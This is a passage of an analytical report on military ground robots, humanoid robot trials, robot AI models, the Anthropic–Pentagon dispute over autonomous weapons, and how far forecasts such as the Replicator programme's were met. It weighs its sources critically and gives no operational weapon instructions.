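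So machines did the most dangerous part of the assault, and infantry came afterwards to hold the captured position. People also made the decision that would be hardest for an autonomous weapon. Someone watching the video read the sign, understood that the men were surrendering and did not detonate the next robot. A human was also in control in January 2026, when three Russians surrendered near Lyman to a robot with a machine gun, although its maker, DevDroid, says the robot can detect and track targets by itself. The Lowy Institute says this was probably the first surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, but Hubina had reported the Kharkiv surrender six months earlier.

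Robots can also support soldiers without replacing them. Jauns.lv reports that an armed robot provided covering fire at Novoplatonivka while Ukrainian soldiers searched and cleared the village. This division of labour suits the robot's abilities, because firing at a place the operator has chosen requires a stable gun and a working link, while searching a village requires going into houses.

In a newer tactic, heavy drones carry armed robots over the front and land them near or behind Russian positions. The robots avoid much of the difficult ground, including minefields, but their operators need links that reach even further. *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive* (Lisunova, 2026) reports that the drones fly 15 to 20 kilometres into the Russian rear and that the unit responsible has completed more than 100 successful operations since January 2026. UNITED24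 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* gives a distance of over 10 kilometres. Lisunova's article is an opinion piece arguing for American support, UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, and neither article gives the number of failed attempts.

The largest reported robot attack failed. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), Russian channels published footage in early November 2026 that they said showed an attack by 28 Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman. Eighteen reportedly carried two single-shot anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried charges meant to explode with the vehicle. Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots, and drones stopped them by crashing into them and exploding or by dropping munitions on them.

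The details come from the Russian side, and the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. Axe nevertheless calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, though he says the video does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack the Russian positions. It is also unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part.

Axe argues that the next 28 might get through, because the robots are cheap and smaller robotic attacks succeeded during Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian counteroffensive in the same area. That is possible, but in Vivaldi the Ukrainians also used electronic warfare to hold back Russian drones. At 15 km/h, about the top speed Bidochko gives for these robots, crossing five kilometres of open ground takes twenty minutes. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h covers the same distance in three minutes. Better targeting software would not have made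 the 28 robots faster or harder to see, so greater autonomy might have added little to their battlefield capability.

### Whether remote control is enough

Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that machines can take over dangerous tasks on mined and broken ground, but weak evidence for autonomous infantry, because people still supply the perception and judgement that a robotic soldier would need to supply itself. The Lowy Institute writes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and urban buildings and to hold ground. The reason may be partly organisational. A battalion commander told Euromaidan Press that most brigades still lacked a working specialised robot unit in June 2026 (*As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, 2026). With more training, units could use remotely operated robots for more of the fighting without any advance in AI.

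This suggests that autonomous infantry may be unnecessary. An army that mainly wants to keep its people out of enemy fire can achieve much of that by having them control robots from a basement several kilometres away. How much this reduces casualties is uncertain, though. The Modern War Institute article says that Ukraine's General Staff reports up to 30 percent fewer casualties thanks to robots, but Bidochko describes the figure as a 2024 model's estimate of what systematic use could achieve.

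Jamming and a shortage of people are the usual reasons given for expecting that armies will have to automate. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator, and Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that many Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. Supply runs, however, need relatively few drivers. One robot described by the Lowy Institute spent 88.5 hours on the move during 18 trips, or about five hours per trip. If that was typical, about 200 robots were moving on missions at any moment in October, and about 600 people working eight-hour shifts could have driven them all. This estimate leaves out failed missions, mechanics and the pilots of the drones overhead, but the drivers are still a small part of a large army. The shortage matters more in an attack, when 28 robots may need 28 operators at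 once.

Jamming is the better argument for autonomy, but mainly for autonomous driving. Software that follows a scanned route and turns back when the link fails would solve much of the problem, and the October run near Kharkiv suggests that a basic version is feasible now. An operator could still approve each shot, perhaps from a single still image, which takes far less data than continuous video. That would not work if the robot lost contact completely and then met an armed man in a doorway. Its owners would have to let the software decide whether to shoot or accept that they might lose the robot. As long as robots are cheap and carry no passengers, accepting that risk will often be the better choice.

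## Trials of humanoid robots and of the AI that would direct them

A robotic soldier would have to do the work of the people who now drive Ukraine's ground robots, and also walk, climb and use its hands. It would need a body that still works after falling into a ditch, physical skills that carry over to unfamiliar places, and enough judgement to know what to do there, including whom not to shoot. Engineers are much further along with the body than with the judgement, so a video of a robot marching with a rifle is weaker evidence than it seems that robotic soldiers will be feasible soon.

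### The Phantom in Ukraine

In February 2026 the San Francisco start-up Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre.

Accounts of what the robots did there differ. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), a Time report that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted with additions as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), says they went to support reconnaissance at the front. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, which retells a CNBC report, describes tests of logistics in hazardous areas. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Euronews that the trials had included mapping the insides of buildings, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. But in *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, he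 describes the test as solely "supply pickup", meant to show that a two-legged robot can carry supplies indoors so that a soldier doesn't have to risk being shot, and adds that he does not want to "overstate" the pilot. The supply-pickup account is easier to believe, because Pathak sells the robots and has no obvious reason to understate what they did.

Reports disagree even on the robot's load and speed. Dagens gives a load of 40 kilograms and a speed of about 1 metre per second. Verkkouutiset, a Finnish news site, gives the same load but a speed of about 6 km/h (1.7 metres per second). The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* also gives the faster speed, but puts the load at 44 pounds (20 kilograms). Perhaps someone mistook pounds for kilograms. Pathak gave Euronews a figure of 25 to 30 kilograms.

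The price is also unclear. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* puts it at about $150,000. According to 24 Kanal's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*, Pathak told Reuters in July 2026 that governments pay about $300,000 for the logistics and reconnaissance version.

| Phantom MK-1 | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
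|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.75 m | 1.8 m |
| Load | 20 kg | 40 kg |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| Purchase price | about $100,000 | about $300,000 |

An infantry soldier often carries more than 30 kilograms, so it matters whether a Phantom can carry 20 kilograms or 40. With a 20-kilogram limit, it could carry a rifle, ammunition and some water, but it couldn't replace a soldier as a porter.

Almost everything favourable about the trial comes from Foundation. Pathak claimed that the robots proved their potential for supply work and promised that the next model will have "superhuman abilities". None of the accounts gives the number of supply runs, the distance, the number of falls or the share of the walking that an operator controlled. The company's record is also a reason for some caution. In 2024, CNBC reported that Foundation had told investors that General Motors had committed money and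 placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied it, and Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc confirmed the denial and said he was embarrassed by the marketing material, The Next Web reports.

The Phantoms in Ukraine did not fight. Headlines about armed humanoids in 2027 are based on Pathak's remark that he expects to begin testing ways of arming them "as early as next year". He also hopes to have robots with the US military, and on front lines if needed, within 12 to 18 months. Neither is a forecast that a Phantom will shoot at anybody in 2027. A Phantom can already hold a gun, which is the easy part of arming it. Campbell watched one brandish a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 at the company's headquarters in February 2026.

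Foundation says that a human will have to approve any use of force. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require this, though Campbell and The Next Web both repeat the common misreading that it does. The promise is company policy, which Foundation could change. Foundation also aims to rely less on remote control over time. The Next Web sees a conflict between this aim and the promise, but the two are compatible if software takes over the walking and a person still chooses the targets.

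### Falls, batteries and broken motors

During Campbell's visit to the company's headquarters, a Phantom collapsed more than once, even though there was no mud or rubble. This is the clearest independent evidence about how well the robot's body works.

Other humanoids have similar trouble. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* that a robot from the research institute IHMC failed to fill a bucket and then collapsed at a US Army competition in October 2026. Some failure was likely, because the Army had asked for more than current humanoids can do. Williams (2026) writes in *China prepares humanoid robots for war* that some robots at Chinese robot games in August ran 100 metres in less time than Usain Bolt's world record, while others became famous for falling. Robots that run fast on a flat track may still trip over obstacles such as sandbags.

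A rough calculation shows why falls do so much damage. A robot that falls a height *h* and comes to rest over a distance *d* decelerates at an average of about *h*/*d* times gravity. In a fall of 0.9 metres, roughly hip height, soft mud that gives way by 6 centimetres produces about 15 g, while a hard floor and a stiff shell that together give way by only 1 centimetre produce about 90 g. Foundation says the MK-1 tolerates 12 to 15 g and the Phantom 2 nearly 100 g. If both figures are right, the MK-1 could survive a fall in a field but perhaps not one in a stairwell, and the Phantom 2 could survive both. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested this.

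An 80-kilogram robot that falls is also dangerous to anyone next to it. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, told Campbell that a person who falls next to a baby knows how to land without hurting it, and he questioned whether a humanoid could do the same.

Batteries limit where a humanoid can work. Ukrinform reports that the MK-1 lacks the battery life for large-scale use. The Phantom 2 has a three-kilowatt-hour battery, which would last three to six hours if a loaded humanoid draws between 500 and 1,000 watts, though that range is a guess. At 1.7 metres per second, the robot would need almost five hours to reach a front-line position 15 kilometres away and return, even if it never stopped or hid. Wheeled and tracked robots already make such trips faster. A humanoid is better suited to the short walk from a vehicle to a cellar, which seems to be what Foundation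 tested.

Repair is harder to judge because there seem to be no public figures for how often humanoids break down in the field. The MK-1 depends on about 20 motors, and Campbell notes that a minor glitch can disable any of them. The small risk of each motor failing adds to the risk of a breakdown, just as small risks compound over the steps of a long task. If a knee motor fails, somebody has to move the 80-kilogram robot to a workshop.

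Foundation says the Phantom 2 is waterproof and dustproof. Politis gives its load as about 80 kilograms, but Ukrinform reports that it will carry double the first model's load, which would be closer to 40 kilograms. Sealing the case and fitting a bigger battery are ordinary engineering problems that a competent company can solve in three years. The US Army is also backing a humanoid with ballistic protection, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). Armour adds weight, which worsens the problems with balance, battery life and falling, so it will partly offset other improvements. Still, a humanoid body rugged enough for short, supervised jobs looks feasible by 2029.

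### Armed robots on four legs

Balancing is much easier on four legs than on two. A four-legged robot can lift one foot and stay balanced on the other three, while a walking biped has only one foot on the ground for much of each stride. If a four-legged robot loses power, it drops a short distance and usually lands on its belly. It also carries a gun low, where recoil has less leverage to tip it over.

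China has repeatedly shown armed four-legged robots. CNews' *Китай выпустил человекоподобного робота-солдата* (2026) describes a "robot wolf" from the state arms company Norinco that carries an automatic weapon on its back. Antena 3's *China a prezentat soldatul robot umanoid* reports on a smaller version that carries explosives for one-way attacks. In a Chinese amphibious landing scenario from 2025, armed wolves were to hit targets from about 90 metres, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα: Παρουσίασε το πρώτο ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ-στρατιώτη* (2026). This record is much weaker than that of Ukraine's tracked robots, because it consists of exercises and state television footage in which nobody was trying to destroy the machines. But a remotely operated gun on four legs needs no scientific advance, and armies could field it in large numbers within the period.

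In December 2026, Norinco's robot wolves appeared on television with a humanoid robot in a helmet and body armour. The humanoid crawled under barbed wire and placed an explosive tube. It also crouched and waved three wolves forward. This gesture was presumably for show, because the humanoid carries a communications unit that links it to the other machines by optical fibre or 5G.

A reporter then put on a wearable control device, and the humanoid copied her as she crouched, stood up and reached out. Antena 3 quotes her as acknowledging that the "brain" of humanoid robots has not yet developed far enough. At least in that part of the demonstration, a person controlled the humanoid remotely, as operators do with Ukrainian ground robots.

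China's plans go further than its demonstrations. Reuters examined more than a hundred official Chinese documents and concluded in September 2026 that the military was speeding up research on humanoids and planning for their possible deployment. One document, by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, describes a scenario in which six humanoids, robot dogs or drones clear a building alongside ground troops. CNews does not mention any trial of it. From 29 December 2026, China will also require licences to export some advanced walking robots because they could be used for reconnaissance and handling explosives, both of which a remotely operated machine can do.

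France 24 established that videos shared online of a Chinese humanoid robot army were AI-generated.

### How robots learn to use their hands

A person in a control suit can supply a robot with skills for as long as the link holds. For a robot that must act without one, developers are betting on robot foundation models. Such a model receives images from the robot's cameras, the current positions of its joints and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink". It then works in a loop:

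1. The software converts the images and the words into lists of numbers.
2. A large neural network, which has usually learned from pictures and text on the internet beforehand, combines these lists to work out which objects matter and where they are.
3. The network produces a short series of movements for the arms and grippers, often covering about a second.
4. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

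The network learns a probability distribution over the robot's next few actions, given the instruction and what the robot observes. Most of the training data comes from people operating robots by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training adjusts the network until the movements it produces resemble the recorded ones. Material from the internet helps the robot recognise a mug it has never handled, but contains little about how hard to grip one.

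If a robot that learned by copying recordings reaches slightly too far to the left, it sees a scene slightly unlike those recordings, so its next movement is a little worse. These errors can build up until it misses the object entirely. Developers therefore also record people correcting mistakes, or let the robot practise and reward it for success.

Foundation uses a related method. Politis reports that the Phantom runs on world models, which learn from video and simulation to predict how a scene will change. A robot with a good world model can compare possible movements before making one. The Next Web instead describes a large language model that translates instructions into motion. The two descriptions could both be right if the language model plans the task and the world model helps carry it out.

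Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, ran one of the more demanding tests of these methods in 2025. Its paper *π0.5* describes a two-armed robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly a hundred homes, and the robot did better in new homes as the number of training homes grew. It could generalize to new homes, whereas a few years earlier most such robots worked only in the laboratory where they had trained. But the company ran the test itself, and the robot moved on wheels and did not always succeed at the first attempt.

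Results were less encouraging in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest held the same year that set entrants 50 household tasks in realistic simulated homes. *Task Adaptation of Vision-Language-Action Model* (2025), by Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, describes the winning entry, which built on π0.5 and scored 26 percent, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Both results are more than a year old, and robots have probably improved a good deal since. But searching a bedroom that may contain a gunman is much harder than tidying one, because a household robot can drop a plate and try again, and it doesn't face booby traps.

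Some roboticists doubt that more recordings of this kind will be enough. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not capture. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He thinks speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already knew how to record the right information with microphones and cameras, whereas there is no comparable tradition of recording touch.

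The argument is stronger for some military tasks than for others. A soldier in thick gloves feels little but can still open a door or carry a crate, so cameras and crude force sensors may be enough for those tasks. Clearing a jammed rifle in the dark, applying a tourniquet and feeling for a wire under loose soil depend much more on touch. A robot could therefore be useful for carrying loads long before it could do most of a soldier's manual work.

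### General-purpose AI in charge of machines

Even a robot that can handle objects perfectly needs software to choose its next action. For this, developers increasingly use general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents.

The most warlike public test took place in February 2026, when Scout AI told its Fury software where a blue enemy vehicle had last been seen. According to Campbell, seven AI agents then planned the attack, sent out ground vehicles and drones, found the target and attacked it without further human help. Collin Otis, the company's chief technology officer, claims that nobody had done the whole sequence without a human before.

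This may not make Fury an autonomous weapon, because it may have been looking for a vehicle that a person had already singled out. A single staged success is also not enough to estimate a failure rate. The published account does not show what Fury would have done if a blue delivery van had been parked where the enemy vehicle was supposed to be.

Results are less impressive in tests whose failures were published. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs had general-purpose models direct a robot based on a vacuum cleaner through household errands, such as finding and delivering butter. The best model scored 40 percent, while people averaged 95 percent. The models had the most trouble with planning multi-step routes and understanding what the people around them needed. Today's models are considerably stronger and would probably score higher, but the tasks were very easy and the robot did them in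 an office rather than under fire.

None of these tests measured the kind of judgement that combat requires. Campbell gives the example of a child holding open scissors who runs towards a soldier. A person sees at once that there is little danger. A current model would probably describe the picture correctly in a few seconds. But a weapon must get such cases right almost every time, quickly, from a blurred image, and when an enemy may be imitating a harmless person.

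### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic, a leading AI company, had supplied its Claude models to the US military for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models such as Claude, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026).

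He did not object to such weapons in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current models make too many errors, that they cannot be relied on for the judgement trained soldiers show, and that the necessary safeguards do not exist yet. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but he wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted. His claim about reliability applies to general-purpose models, not to a Phalanx gun or a module that follows a marked tank.

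By Amodei's account, the Pentagon answered that it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk" and use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force it to drop the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. On 28 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. Several competitors, including xAI, made their own agreements with the government.

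The Pentagon's answer addressed who decides how the military uses a product, but not whether the product works. Campbell notes that Anthropic's two restrictions, on autonomous killing and on surveillance of Americans, were consistent with existing government practice. A buyer can reasonably refuse to let a supplier write its rules even if it does not believe the models are ready to fire weapons. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Pentagon officials thought Amodei was wrong about reliability.

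His statement deserves some weight because Anthropic sees more of its models' failures than outsiders do, and because the position put valuable contracts at risk. But he was speaking for a company whose reputation depends on caution, and the statement contains no error rates.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR's tests of AI agents provide the numbers that the dispute lacked, though for software work. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then estimates the length at which a model's success rate falls to a given level. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in 2026, that length was at least 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only about 3 hours at 80 percent.

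Even an 80 percent success rate is far below what anyone would accept from a weapon that decides whom to shoot. METR's method assumes that the odds of success shrink by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, which allows a rough extrapolation. Task length falls from 16 hours at 50 percent success (odds of 1 to 1) to 3 hours at 80 percent (4 to 1). That is about 2.4 halvings, so each halving multiplies the odds by nearly 1.8. Reaching 99 percent (99 to 1) takes about eight halvings from 16 hours.

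| Success rate | Longest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 16 hours | METR's measurement |
| 80% | about 3 hours | METR's measurement |
| 90% | about 70 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99.9% | about 14 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last rows are illustrations and could be badly wrong. METR has few tasks long enough to estimate the 16-hour figure precisely, and a handful of faulty test questions would make a model look much less reliable on short tasks than it is. If the chance of failure per minute were instead constant, the 80 percent result would imply 99 percent reliability on tasks of about 8 minutes. Both methods reduce the task length from hours to minutes, so an AI reported to be capable of two days of work could still be too unreliable to leave alone for 15 minutes.

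These results may not carry over to robots. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and undo the change, but a robot cannot undo a shot or a fall down the stairs. The agent also receives its information as exact text, and its computer does nothing further until the agent issues its next command. Training the agent is cheaper too, because a company can run thousands of copies of a software task at once, whereas a physical robot practises in real time and breaks.

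The time a person needs for a software task is a fair guide to how hard the task is for an AI. Moravec's observation suggests that it is a bad guide for physical tasks, so nobody can convert a 16-hour time horizon in software into an equivalent time horizon for clearing houses.

Some of the progress should still transfer to robots. A better general-purpose model is better at interpreting orders, planning and detecting when a plan has failed. It can also write and correct the code that controls a machine. Rapid gains in software are therefore a reason to expect better robot planners by 2029. They are a weaker reason to expect better balance or touch, and they provide little evidence of how a model would behave when an enemy is trying to trick it.

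### Whether a robot soldier should look like a soldier

LeBlanc, who served 14 years in the Marines, argues for the human shape because the US military owns huge numbers of machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees built for human hands. He told Campbell that a robot with hands could use them all.

Armies can convert equipment built for soldiers to unmanned use without a humanoid robot. Ukrainian crews already bolt ordinary machine guns to tracked robots, and an army that wants a driverless Humvee can connect a computer to its steering and brakes, which is much simpler than teaching a humanoid to drive. For any single piece of equipment, an adapter is likely to be cheaper than a humanoid. A humanoid has the advantage only if one machine must use many kinds of equipment in turn, and that requires physical skills that robots still lack.

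A better argument for the human shape is that it suits buildings and trenches. Stairs, ladders, door handles and narrow passages in trenches all fit a body of human size, and LeBlanc mentions low bunkers that drones cannot enter. The shape may also help with training, since videos of people doing a task are easier to use if the robot has similar limbs. Foundation is due to test Phantoms on the Marine Corps' "methods of entry" course, where they would learn to place explosives on doors. Norinco's humanoid also placed a charge. Placing charges is a sensible early job because it is short and dangerous, and a human can choose the door.

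Robots with other shapes can do much of this. Four-legged robots climb stairs, small drones fly through windows, and bomb-disposal robots have had arms for decades. LeBlanc also suggests that a Phantom's warmth could confuse enemy sensors by making it look like a person. That would also draw attacks from drones that target infantry, and a heated dummy would be a far cheaper decoy.

Specialised machines are much cheaper than the Phantom. One Ukrainian platoon leader estimates that ground robots survive up to ten missions near the front. If a $150,000 Phantom lasted ten missions, replacing it would cost $15,000 per mission, or $750 per kilogram delivered at a full load of 20 kilograms. A $20,000 machine, roughly the price of Ukraine's Zmiy demining robot, would cost $2,000 per mission if it lasted as long, and the Phantom would have to survive 75 missions to match that. Pathak expects the Phantom's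 price to fall below $20,000 once Foundation has built half a million, which would remove most of the difference, but armies cannot buy it at that price now. The Next Web concludes that the battlefield has so far favoured wheeled robots over legged ones.

A team of different machines can also provide generality. In Scout AI's test, software directed several kinds of ground and air vehicles, each doing what it was built for. The Chinese building-clearing scenario likewise mixes machines and human troops. In such a team, a drone could look through the windows, a four-legged robot could carry the gun and a humanoid could open the doors, with a person approving each shot. The humanoid would be one more specialised machine, and an army could leave it out where an explosive charge would open the door just as well.

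Pathak does not expect humanoids to replace drones. He told Euronews that they make sense only for missions that need precision, such as entering a building and sparing the people and property inside, since a bomb is a cheaper way to destroy everything. But deciding whom to spare takes more judgement than any other part of the job. Until software can make that decision, a humanoid in an inhabited house needs a human operator and a communications link that works through the walls.

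## Forecasts, production targets and what was delivered

Foundation's plan to begin testing armed Phantoms in 2027 is one of many predictions about when armies will get autonomous machines. Most can't be checked yet, but the few that can give some idea of how far to trust the rest. The most informative case is Replicator, an American programme whose founders publicly committed to a rough number and a deadline.

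### Replicator's missing thousands

Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She promised "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems across several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" means cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Replicator was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles.

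*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is the founders' own account (Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter). Before the announcement, a small team checked whether the armed services had already funded, or requested funding for, enough nearly ready systems. The team concluded that thousands were feasible, and the founders put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The promise therefore relied on existing hardware rather than an expected breakthrough.

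The Replicator initiative also used the word "autonomous" loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists two loitering munitions, the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, along with an undersea vehicle and two small drones that the Army uses for reconnaissance. Even complete success would not have given the US thousands of weapons that choose their own targets.

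In December 2024, Aditi Kumar said Replicator was "in good shape" to provide the promised thousands of drones within eight months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. Kumar was deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated the work. In January 2025, just before she left office, Hicks also said Replicator was on track.

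By the deadline, Replicator had apparently delivered only hundreds of drones. That figure comes mainly from T.S. Allen, who directed the programme's first phase until early summer 2025. At an event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said that by the time he left, his team had delivered hundreds and had put "thousands more on contract". The Congressional Research Service cites the same event, so it is not independent confirmation. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025) reports that several current and former officials suggested hundreds, but the Pentagon would not give a figure. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is secret. Steckler writes that most of the drones were Switchblades.

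Allen's count stops about two months before the deadline, and Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether industry caught up in time. To reach even 2,000, manufacturers would have had to deliver more drones in those two months than in the whole programme before them. That is possible if a production line was just starting up, but it's unlikely. The programme may well have reached its target of thousands since then, which would make Replicator late rather than a complete failure.

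### Why Replicator was late

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that procurement was a large part of the problem. The programme had no budget line of its own and used the armed services' money, and the services insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers making these decisions may have lacked the necessary technical knowledge. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition.

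Hicks and Sherman defend leaving the purchases to the services, because they think a central office would have changed little in the long run. They emphasise the budget instead. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and passed no regular one for 2025, so spending stayed largely frozen. Kumar said at the Brookings event that the team had not expected money to be the constraint, since it planned to move unspent funds from other programmes. She added that it had knowingly taken a risk on new companies that might not be able to build hundreds or thousands of units in time. As far as she remembered, even the Switchblade, chosen because its design was ready, was being built in single digits.

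The Switchblade's price can't explain the delay, because at Steckler's figure of roughly $100,000 each, 2,000 would have cost $200 million, a fifth of the planned budget. Slow contracts, late funding and small factories are more likely causes. Everyone who offered an explanation had a stake in it, but none of them blamed software that failed to find targets. Replicator is therefore good evidence of how slowly the Pentagon buys things in peacetime, but it provides little evidence about whether autonomous targeting works.

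In October 2023 Bill Greenwalt, an outside military analyst, told Congress that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines", except in very limited circumstances. He seems to have been right, and Kumar seems to have been wrong despite having far better information and only eight months left to predict.

### Orders that moved faster

The Pentagon can field a drone quickly. In summer 2025 a small company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, and less than a year later the US was using it in combat in the war with Iran. Steckler reports that the company may have had as few as fifteen employees. It had reverse-engineered LUCAS from Iran's Shahed, so it began with a design that had already worked in large numbers. It is unclear how many the company can build. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before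 launch, so copying it quickly doesn't show that a drone that searches for targets could be built as fast.

Ukraine's orders for ground robots are much larger. News Anyway reports that the country contracted 25,000 in the first half of 2026, twice the total for 2025, and that President Zelensky set a target of producing 50,000 by the end of the year. An official at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, expected Ukraine to exceed the target once brigades' direct purchases were included. As Replicator showed, though, contracted systems are not always delivered.

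At October's pace of about 31,000 missions a month, Ukraine would use up between 38,000 and 75,000 robots a year if each lasted five to ten missions. An output of 50,000 a year would therefore roughly sustain that pace, though robots that work further from the front last longer. Replacing most front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year, according to an estimate in the same article. Humans drive nearly all of these machines, so the orders are a good sign for mass production but little evidence of progress in autonomy.

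The US Army has an even bigger target. Its secretary, Daniel Driscoll, said in November 2025 that it wanted to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. American factories will struggle to make that many because they depend on Chinese batteries and rare-earth minerals, and avoiding Chinese components is expensive. American workers also earn about ten times as much as comparable workers in Ukraine. A Ukrainian drone guided by fibre-optic cable won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with a score of 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The judging criteria included ease of use and speed of production, and this remotely piloted drone did very well on both. If the Army gets its million drones, many may also be piloted by cable.

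### What people now expect

Amy McAuliffe, the weapons specialist at Notre Dame, writes in Salon that a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is "plausible within the next few years". She bases this on the pace of Russian and Ukrainian drone production and on the advantages of drones that jamming cannot stop and that need fewer operators. This is a cautious forecast for armies that make millions of drones a year. By one reading it has already come true, since the reported 30 to 50 V2U flights a day would total at least 900 a month. That reading is wrong if the V2U is less autonomous than analysts think, or if McAuliffe means thousands of drones in the air at once.

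Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). That could mean a drone that chooses whom to attack, or software at a headquarters that proposes targets for officers to approve. The second is close to existing practice. According to an American official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the Pentagon's targeting capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The US struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day, so finding targets was probably no longer what limited the bombing.

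The expert who told UNN that operators would keep guiding drones to the target area does not expect operators to disappear in the short or even the medium term. He says a drone that loses contact after reaching that area can search for and identify the target by itself. If it also attacked without approval, it would be autonomous, so he and McAuliffe could both be right. Irina Terekh, the head of the manufacturer Fire Point, wants a human to make the final decision, which is as much a view about what should happen as a forecast.

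| Claim | Date | Who made it, and their interest | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of Replicator systems by August 2025 | August 2023 | Hicks, who launched the programme | Hundreds by about June 2025; later total secret |
| The Pentagon can't buy that fast | October 2023 | Greenwalt, an outside analyst | Apparently right |
| Replicator is on track | December 2024 | Kumar, who helped run it | Apparently wrong |
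| At least a million drones for the US Army in two to three years | November 2025 | Driscoll, whose service would buy them | Due by late 2028 |
| 50,000 Ukrainian ground robots in 2026 | 2026 | Zelensky, who needs factories to expand | 25,000 ordered by mid-year; deliveries unclear |
| Tests of armed Phantoms from 2027 | 2026 | Pathak, who sells them | Open |
| AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 | October 2026 | Zelensky, whose country uses AI drones and is attacked by them | Open, and vague |
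| Hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years | 2026 | McAuliffe, an academic worried about losing human control | Depends on whether the V2U counts |
| Operators stay through the medium term | 2026 | Expert interviewed by UNN | Holding |

Only the Replicator claims have deadlines that have clearly passed. That is too few to calculate anyone's accuracy, but it does suggest discounting dates given by the people responsible for meeting them. Sceptics can also be wrong, as can enthusiasts who are right about the machine but forget that the enemy will respond. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone*, an essay published by Georgetown University's security studies review, describes how French naval thinkers in the late 19th century expected small, cheap torpedo boats to make big warships obsolete. Navies responded with nets, fast-firing guns and a new type of ship, the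 destroyer. Forecasters who count drones but ignore nets, decoys and interceptors could make the same mistake.

### Why armies are slow to use what works

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, argues that a weapon can work and still take years to change how an army fights. His best example, from his own service, is the Army's attempt from 2014 to pair Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that was slow to launch and performed badly in wind and rain. Some units stopped using their Shadows when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea. Officers had good reasons to report success and could not easily report that the idea was failing.

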